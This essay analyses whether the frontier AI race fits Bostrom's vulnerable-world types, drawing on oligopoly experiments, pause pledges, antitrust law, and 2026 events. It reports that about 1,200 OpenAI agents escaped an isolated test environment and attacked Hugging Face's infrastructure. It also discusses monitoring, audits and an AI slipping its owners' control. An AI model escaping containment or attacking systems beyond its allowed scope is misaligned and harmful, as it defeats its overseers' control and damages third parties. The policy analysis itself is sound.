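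| Firms | Production without cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | Some markets produced less, which suggests cooperation |
| 3 | 75 | Production was generally close to this level |
| 4 | 80 | No cooperation, and production was around this level or higher |
| 5 | 83 | No cooperation, and production was around this level or higher |

In some of the markets with four or five firms, profits were close to zero. So a group of five, which is borderline when agreements are binding, seems too large for silent cooperation.

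Later work found a more gradual decline. "Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies" (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with two new experiments, which had 368 participants. Cooperation decreased when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again when it rose from three to four.

Talking can help larger groups cooperate. In "Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion" (2012), Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann compared markets of two, four, six and eight firms, with and without communication. Communication raised profits at every size, most of all in the medium-sized markets. Pairs can often cooperate without talking, so they probably have less to gain from it. Firms that had been able to talk kept cooperating after the experimenters stopped communication.

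The largest number of rivals that counts as "few" could therefore be two or three if they cannot talk, four if they can make binding agreements, as in Selten's model, and some higher number if they can discuss their plans.

### From prices to a race

Most of these experiments have repeated rounds, so a firm that cuts its price in one round may lose profits in later rounds when its rivals respond. If an AI developer launches a superintelligent system, its rivals might not get a chance to respond.

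A standard calculation from the theory of repeated games shows how much the number of firms matters. Suppose n firms share a profit of 1 in each round. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If each round has a chance h of being the last, a firm can expect a total profit of 1/(nh) from continuing to cooperate and 1 from undercutting. Cooperation is then stable only if h is no greater than 1/n, which is 50 per cent for two firms, 20 per cent for five and 10 per cent for ten.

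If each generation of AI models is a round, developers who think a decisive system is many generations away have reason to cooperate, even if there are ten of them. But h rises as they get closer to it. If they come to believe that the next generation has a one in four chance of ending the race, then on this calculation three developers can still cooperate but five cannot. Cooperation would break down first in the larger group, when the systems were becoming most dangerous.

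In the market experiments, partial cooperation is also a partial success. If four of five firms keep their prices high, they may still make some extra profit. If four of five AI developers are careful and one is reckless, the result may be devastation when k is 1, but the four would be more than enough to prevent it when k is 3. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the gap in Bostrom's typology than to the race in endnote 29.

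An experiment by Alphons van de Kragt, John Orbell and Robyn Dawes is closer to the safety standard example. In "The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems" (1983), they put people in groups of seven and let each person keep a small sum of money or give it up. If enough people gave it up (three or five, depending on the group), all seven received a larger bonus. Groups that could talk beforehand chose exactly as many contributors as they needed and earned the bonus.

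This suggests that a small group can solve such a problem without repeated rounds. But the participants knew the threshold, and a contributor gave up only a few dollars. Nobody knows how many careless AI developers it would take to devastate civilization, and a company that agreed to be careful might lose its whole business to a rival.

### Regimes that reach the threshold together

One objection to a new category is that Bostrom already covers groups whose members can cause devastation only together. In endnote 48, he imagines political leaders who would kill a very large share of their own populations to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually backfire by causing revolts and wrecking the economy. A centralised AI police force and robot workers could remove those restraints. If several regimes together reached the threshold for devastation, Bostrom would count it as a special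 case of Type-2a.

He thinks the danger may be smaller than it sounds, because the same technology would weaken the motive. A ruler with an AI police force could stay in power without killing many people, and automation might create enough wealth to give all citizens a high standard of living.

In this case k is usually more than 1. Even in one of the two most populous countries, a regime acting alone would have to kill more than 80 per cent of its people to reach the threshold of 1.23 billion deaths. If the regimes in both countries each killed half of their people, they would reach it together.

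A defender of the third category could reply that the regimes in endnote 48 are not a small group in the relevant sense. Each kills its own citizens for domestic reasons that it would still have if every other regime were peaceful. The five developers' choices, by contrast, depend on what they expect each other to do.

The reply shows that the two cases differ, but not that they need different types. "Safe first strike" involves a lot of strategic interaction and is still Type-2a. It would be simpler to divide Type-2a into cases where one actor is enough and cases where several are needed, and to ask separately whether the actors respond to one another. The objection therefore succeeds against adding a new type alongside Type-2a and Type-2b, but not against subdividing Type-2a.

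### The lack of a sharp boundary

A category for "few" actors might also be arbitrary, since nobody can say where it ends. The limit is five in Selten's model, but lower in the experiments when firms cannot communicate. If the race grew from five developers to eight, it would be hard to say whether it still belonged in the category.

Many useful classifications have vague boundaries, and so does Type-2b. Five developers and four billion drivers differ enough in number that the distinction is useful even if we are unsure how to classify a group of fifty.

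It would be worse to make the boundary sharp by defining a small group as one that manages to cooperate. Olson rejected a similar definition because calling every group that provided itself with a collective good "small" would have made this part of his theory true by definition, and no evidence could have refuted it. If AI developers failed to agree on a safety standard, that alone should not make them a large group.

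### Whether visibility matters more than number

A more serious objection is that the number of actors may be only a rough guide to whether they notice each other's actions, which is what counts. Olson himself says that a group's ability to act does not, strictly speaking, depend only on its size. An organisation can affect how noticeable its members' actions are by publishing who has contributed. The economist Jerome Rothenberg suggested to Olson that groups might be able to make actions much more noticeable in this way. Olson was doubtful, because he knew of no group that had done much apart from improving information.

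Schelling also thought it mattered whether people can see each other's choices. People can see which colleagues wear ties to work but not which have been vaccinated. Some choices, such as not fouling a public pond, cannot be revealed even by people who want to reveal them. People can adjust to each other when choices are visible and repeated, whereas once-for-all choices are often "taken in the dark".

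By this standard, two developers working in secret might be less of a small group than ten developers under regular inspection. The two would have to guess what each other was doing and might not learn of a dangerous launch until afterwards, while any of the ten could see a rival cut its testing and threaten to do the same.

The best reply is that visibility isn't enough without the power to respond, and that this power usually depends on the number of actors. If every driver could see every car's emissions, a driver who disapproved of her neighbour's could retaliate by driving more, but the neighbour would suffer no noticeable harm. But when one of five developers drops a safety standard, one rival's decision to do the same may noticeably increase the danger to both.

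Larger groups are also harder to monitor. If every developer has to watch every other, three developers form 3 pairs, five form 10, and ten form 45. A central inspector could reduce the work, but the developers would still have to agree on one, and Olson expected larger groups to take more total effort to organise.

This reply treats the number of actors as a cause but not as part of the definition. A category for small groups would have to require that the actors can see and affect one another. Even five developers would fail that test if they trained and used their most capable systems in secret.

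## What the classification changes in practice

If AI developers are Type-2a actors, the obvious model for a remedy is arms control between states. If they are Type-2b actors, the obvious model is a rule that applies to everyone, such as a carbon tax. If they are a small group, agreements among the companies might be enough, though competition law may forbid the most useful ones.

### Remedies by type

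The first two columns of the table follow Bostrom, with some additions for cases where one act is enough. The last column applies the same questions to a small group in which k, the number of actors needed for devastation, is more than 1.

| Remedy | Type-2a | Type-2b | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing what actors want | Could help a lot, even with only a few actors | Hardly helps | Could help if it changes a decisive actor |
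| Caution by one actor | "may not help much" | Does almost nothing | Depends on what the others are doing |
| Punishment after the harm | Too late | Often enough | Too late, except for early breaches |
| Violators the world can tolerate | None, if one act is enough | A few | Up to k − 1 |
| Coordination | Among states | Rules within states, plus pressure on states that free-ride | Among companies, or by a government above them |

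When k is 1, the preferences of a few actors matter a great deal. Suppose each of five developers launches one system every three months, and each launch has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing devastation. The total risk over three months is 4.9 per cent. If the leaders of four developers became careful enough to cut their risk to 0.2 per cent each, the total would fall to 1.8 per cent, and the fifth developer would account for more than half of it.

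Competition could undo some of this improvement. The fifth company might gain customers and become the leader, and investors can replace a chief executive who gives up too much profit. But changing four people's minds in a Type-2b case would have no measurable effect.

Punishing offenders afterwards can work in "worse global warming", where courts would still exist to collect the fines. It would be a poor deterrent against a single devastating launch. If a court valued each life at 1 million dollars, the deaths of 15 per cent of the world's population would cost 1,230 trillion dollars. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* puts the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI at 1 trillion dollars or more, and a company worth 1 trillion could pay less than a thousandth of that cost. If it took a 1 per cent risk of such a disaster, its expected loss would be 10 billion dollars, while the expected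 cost to everyone else would be 12.3 trillion.

Penalties for smaller breaches are more promising, since a regulator can fine a company for skipping a safety test before anyone is hurt.

Bostrom's most controversial remedy, mass surveillance, is less relevant to frontier developers. He proposes it mainly for Type-1, where almost anyone might be building a weapon. He doubts that domestic surveillance would do much against Type-2a and thinks it could even worsen conflicts between states. A regulator of frontier AI would need to watch only a few companies and their data centres, which would intrude much less on private life.

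### One developer pauses for three months

Suppose one of the five developers stops training and launching new systems for three months, while its existing products stay on sale.

If the race is Type-2a and k is 1, the pause lowers the risk during those months from 4.9 to 3.9 per cent, provided the rivals don't change their behaviour. If devastation means 1.23 billion deaths, that is almost 12 million fewer expected deaths. The benefit is large even though about four-fifths of the danger remains.

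Much of this benefit may only be a delay, since a developer that launches the same system three months later with the same flaws has only postponed the risk. The pause does lasting good if the developer uses the time to find the flaws, or if governments and other researchers use it to prepare. Bostrom thinks buying a little time can be worthwhile for this reason, but he does not expect it to solve a long-lasting vulnerability.

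The rivals could also cancel the benefit if they saw a chance to pull ahead and cut their own testing. If each of the four raised its risk from 1 per cent to about 1.25 per cent, the total would be back at 4.9 per cent. But if two of the four also paused, the risk during those months would fall to 2 per cent. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, rivals have a reason to be more careful when a competitor leaves, but that doesn't really apply when the competitor will be back in three months.

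If the race is Type-2b, the pause should make practically no difference, and the rivals should have no reason to react. Suppose the harm builds up evenly over ten years and each of the five developers contributes a fifth of it. Three months of one developer's work would then account for one two-hundredth of the total. The pause would prevent less than that, because customers would keep using the existing products and handing work over to them. Still, one two-hundredth is a very large share for an actor that Type-2b supposes to be insignificant. If 8.2 billion people contributed equally over the same ten years, three months of one person's contribution would be about one part in 330 billion.

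For a small group in which k is 3, the effect of a pause depends on how many developers are careless. If three are careless and one of them pauses, the danger disappears for three months. If four are careless, the pause achieves nothing because three remain. Rivals also respond differently than in a race with a single winner. If two developers are careless and one pauses, a careful developer can safely drop its precautions, because only two careless developers would be active. It might then be reluctant to give up this advantage when the first one returns.

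These predictions test the Type-2b reading fairly clearly, because only that reading predicts that rivals will not react to the pause. They do not distinguish Type-2a from a small group, since rivals could race harder or pause too in either case.

### Pledges that depend on what others do

A developer can reduce its fear of being overtaken by promising to pause only if its rivals do. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic also argued that pausing alone would change which company led without giving the world a better way to decide what to do next.

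Conditional pledges can leave every developer waiting for another to pause first. Suppose the first of five developers will pause whatever the others do, the second will pause once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on. Then all five will pause. But if the first developer also waits for one other to pause, nobody will, even though the other four are as willing as before.

An unconditional first mover could therefore matter much more than its own share of the risk suggests, but only if its rivals are willing to follow. As Felstead recalls, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter in 2023 asking all developers to pause certain training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

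Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a more detailed arrangement, which Felstead describes:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and look for ways to make it safe.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

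Having a failed test trigger the pause avoids the problem of who pauses first. Developers also don't need to settle now exactly when to stop, though they must agree on the tests, and a developer that expects to fail has a reason to argue for easier ones.

The arrangement depends on each developer knowing that the others have stopped. One way to check is to place independent evaluators inside the companies. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators lasting access of the kind employees have. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this access, which would cover internal systems, training processes and safety practices, as the first of three escalating steps. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is one candidate for the job.

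Any company can admit evaluators without waiting for the rest, so admitting them is a useful first step for a small group whose members cannot see what the others are doing. However, evaluators who report only to the company they inspect will not reassure its rivals. Somebody outside the company has to learn at least whether it has paused.

### When safety cooperation looks like a cartel

Under the small-group reading, rivals should talk to each other, agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them, as the members of a cartel do.

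Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms, as Felstead explained in an earlier article for Lawfare. But some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements among competitors to limit output are usually illegal per se too, and a joint pause might count as such an agreement.

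Felstead argues that the legal risk depends on how companies organise the pause. If each company decides for itself, the risk is low, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. If the companies formally agree to pause, their agreement could be illegal per se. He also considers an intermediate design, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers any pauses. This would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

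Notification, verification and penalties for defecting make a pause credible by helping rivals trust one another, but they also make it legally dangerous because they would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once tried to justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from them. But the prospect of years in court and triple damages could stop a company's lawyers from approving the plan.

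Antitrust specialists disagree about how a court would rule. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers have trapped themselves by talking about slowing down. He says they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as merely a consequence.

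*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside frontier companies that collaboration could attract regulators' attention, and notes that Anthropic had asked for guidance on what the law allows. *The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, reports that the outgoing Biden administration withdrew in December 2024 the general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a replacement in 2026 but had not issued one by July.

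The question became more urgent on 12 September, when Amodei's essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Much of the alleged coordination consists of public statements that the companies' leaders made on the day of the essay.

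The plaintiffs object to companies coordinating a slowdown without the government. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they accept individual companies slowing down for safety reasons and companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks they are asking for barriers against new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, also objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

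These are reasonable worries, but keeping out new competitors might also make the race safer, because danger rises with the number of developers in most of the race models. A rule that protected five large companies from a sixth could therefore hurt customers while making everyone safer, though it wouldn't make the five companies more careful.

Some of the disagreement about an antitrust exemption comes from not distinguishing between sharing technical information and coordinating development or releases. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. He may well be right about sharing technical information. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of information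 about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But the article points out that their statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, the talks seemed to be about safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow or halt development. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

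A proposal by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data. It would probably not protect a joint pause, which involves more than sharing information.

Developers already cooperate on the last of these subjects. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. Rivals can therefore work together, but this is weak evidence that they could agree to a pause, because preventing copying protects their revenue and a pause would probably reduce it.

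The law was not much clearer by 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection or existing principles were enough.

### Companies have governments above them

A government could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering the pause itself. If Congress required developers to pause when their models reached certain capabilities, the developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term.

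Bostrom's usual Type-2a actors have no such authority above them. The states in "safe first strike" would all be better off if none of them attacked, but nobody can force them to disarm. Bostrom says the solution would be trivial with effective global governance. A global authority could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect those states as intrusively as necessary. Alternatively, it could keep some weapons of its own in case a state cheated.

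The United States government is already in roughly this position with American developers. It can pass laws that bind all of them, send inspectors and punish those who refuse. An order to five companies would also be much easier to enforce than an order to millions of drivers.

A race confined to American companies may not support the vulnerable world hypothesis at all. Even in the semi-anarchic default condition, states can regulate a handful of companies with enormous data centres. If an ordinary national law could end the race, the world would not need the drastic changes in governance Bostrom has in mind.

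A power the government does not use leaves the companies' incentives unchanged, so the race can still fit the definition of Type-2a. But the danger would then come from the government's failure to act, which is easier to correct than a lack of authority.

A better reply is that the race extends beyond American companies. A US law would not bind developers in China, and the American government may refuse to restrain its own companies for fear of falling behind China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cites his administration's determination to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers". If officials believe this, they will treat a national pause as a unilateral one, and competition between states will prevent the law that could end the race between companies.

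That belief might be wrong. The same paper argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and recommends that the United States improve safety on its own as well as through cooperation. If China is mostly pursuing something else, an American law could reduce the danger considerably without a treaty, and might even keep China from joining the race.

*The Manhattan Trap* suggests that a treaty is possible even if both states are tempted to race. It models their situation as a trust dilemma, like the Trust world of Roussel and colleagues, so inspections that proved both states were holding back could end the race. Such proof would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

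It is disputed whether inspections could prove this. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that verification has historically worked under these conditions. Writing about AI in general, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical and deeply integrated, so inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets (in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

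These views conflict less than they seem to, because inspectors could look for different things. A training run that uses many thousands of advanced chips should be hard to hide, but it may be impossible to tell from outside whether a finished model is being used to plan deliveries or air strikes. A pause on very large training runs is therefore easier to verify than a ban on military AI. The pause would become harder to verify if developers learned to train dangerous systems with far fewer chips.

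Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would enforce common standards, such as watermarks, special hardware or safety protocols, that make military systems recognisable. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. The proposal combines the small-group approach with arms control, but its purpose is to make AI easier to observe rather than to slow its development.

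A pause between states could also create risks. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. A pause could lengthen that period. But in another chapter, Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. A verified pause would partly address Kreps's concern, since each state would learn more about the other through inspections, but a secret or one-sided pause might make the uncertainty worse.

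Negotiations also take time. Bostrom warns that reluctant countries can delay an agreement for decades, while there could be very little time between seeing a danger clearly and needing protection from it. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that continued through two years of negotiations, AI could complete tasks about 64 times as long by the end.

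Bostrom mentions that a single superpower could in theory become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else without negotiations. Applied to AI, this would mean ending the race by winning it. *The Manhattan Trap* explains that this plan is dangerous because the winner might lose control of its own AI, and even if it did not, the people in charge of the system could gain enough power to undermine democracy at home.

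### What developers promised and did in 2026

Developers made several promises in 2026, but they are easier to document than changes in how fast the companies worked.

| Event | Pledge or conduct | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement on pausing, by June | Conditional pledge | Slowing down or pausing if rivals verifiably did too |
| OpenAI's pause after the July breach | Conduct | Stopping some training and slowing other work |
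| Responses to Amodei's essay, 12 September | Pledge | Admitting independent evaluators, in OpenAI's case |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary pledge | Internal controls, audits and regular meetings |

OpenAI's pause followed an accident. In July, about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed its broader development. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training.

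The accident is evidence against treating individual developers as insignificant, because one company's agents attacked another organisation without help from rivals. But the damage was far below the threshold for devastation, so the accident does not show that k is 1.

The rivals reacted, which would not be expected under the Type-2b reading. Amodei cited the breach as a sign that existing safeguards were inadequate. By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, all responded in agreement on the day Amodei's essay came out.

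However, this is better evidence that developers respond to each other than that one developer's pause leads others to pause. The rivals were mostly reacting to an alarming accident and then to a public essay, and they might have said the same things if OpenAI had kept training.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a rival slowed down or sped up during the pause, because companies can start and stop training runs without telling anyone. Even a new model released during the pause would be weak evidence of the rival's response, since the company would have done much of the work beforehand. Evaluators inside the companies could provide better evidence.

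According to ETV Bharat, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. His message set no limit on training and no date for slowing down, so a company could fully keep that promise and still race.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded to the call without endorsing it. According to Clubic, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, because customers will never buy a dangerous product. This argument is reasonable for faults that affect customers, but weaker for a global catastrophe, where most victims would not be customers and nobody could switch to another supplier afterwards. Meta's position would matter more if k were 1 than if k were 3, in which case four careful companies would be enough.

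In July, many employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this becomes necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They requested the ability to pause, and someone would still have to decide when to use it.

The government's main response was voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which leaders of several large technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to meet regularly, set safety standards and adopt four layers of control:

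- Internal controls to track whether models behave as intended during training and deployment.
- Internal teams to check that the monitoring works.
- Outside auditors to assess the controls independently.
- An independent committee of each company's board to review the audits and enforce any changes.

The accord could make each company more careful, which would be useful if one unsafe launch were enough to cause devastation. But it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and it does not appear to cover the wider industry. It also does little to reassure rivals, because each company's audit reports go to a committee of its own board, and a competitor would not necessarily learn whether the company had complied.

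Trump called the accord "morally binding" and preferred "tremendous self-policing" to sweeping legislation. But Baker Botts reports that the FTC opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and that a White House task force on superintelligence was considering how to use existing liability laws against companies that do wrong. These measures could punish careless conduct after an accident like the one in July, but they would not stop a company from launching a dangerous system that had not yet hurt anyone.

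By the autumn of 2026, American developers had publicly agreed that the race was dangerous, and some had promised to let outsiders watch them. But they had not made a binding agreement to slow down, and their government had not required one. This is roughly what one would expect from a few powerful actors who notice each other but have no way to commit. The lawsuit makes it even less surprising, since an actual agreement would have strengthened the plaintiffs' case.

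### Whether the label adds anything

Remedies follow from facts about who can do what, so the label may make no difference once those facts are known. Bostrom seems to agree to some extent, since he writes that the changes needed to stabilize the world depend on "the specifics of the vulnerability in question".

Suppose five developers can observe each other and all answer to the same government, and one unsafe launch would be enough for devastation. Calling this a Type-2b vulnerability instead of Type-2a would not change how well any remedy works. But if devastation required three unsafe launches, fewer developers would have to be careful to prevent it, even if the label stayed the same.

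Cases with the same label can also need different remedies. Nuclear-armed states and American AI companies may both be Type-2a actors, but only the companies are subject to a legislature. Cars and CFCs both appear in Bostrom's discussion of Type-2b, but a few chemical manufacturers are much easier to regulate than every driver.

The label is more useful when people do not yet know the facts or have not thought about which ones matter. An engineer who compares her company to a single motorist may be assuming that its restraint could not affect the total risk or its rivals' decisions. Asking whether the race is Type-2b would prompt her to check both assumptions. A legislator who borrows a remedy from climate policy might accept a rule that most developers follow, but would need to know that one exception could be fatal.

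The label "Type-2a" can mislead people too, because it brings to mind nuclear weapons and treaties between hostile states. A government that thinks only in those terms might wait for an agreement with China before regulating domestic companies.
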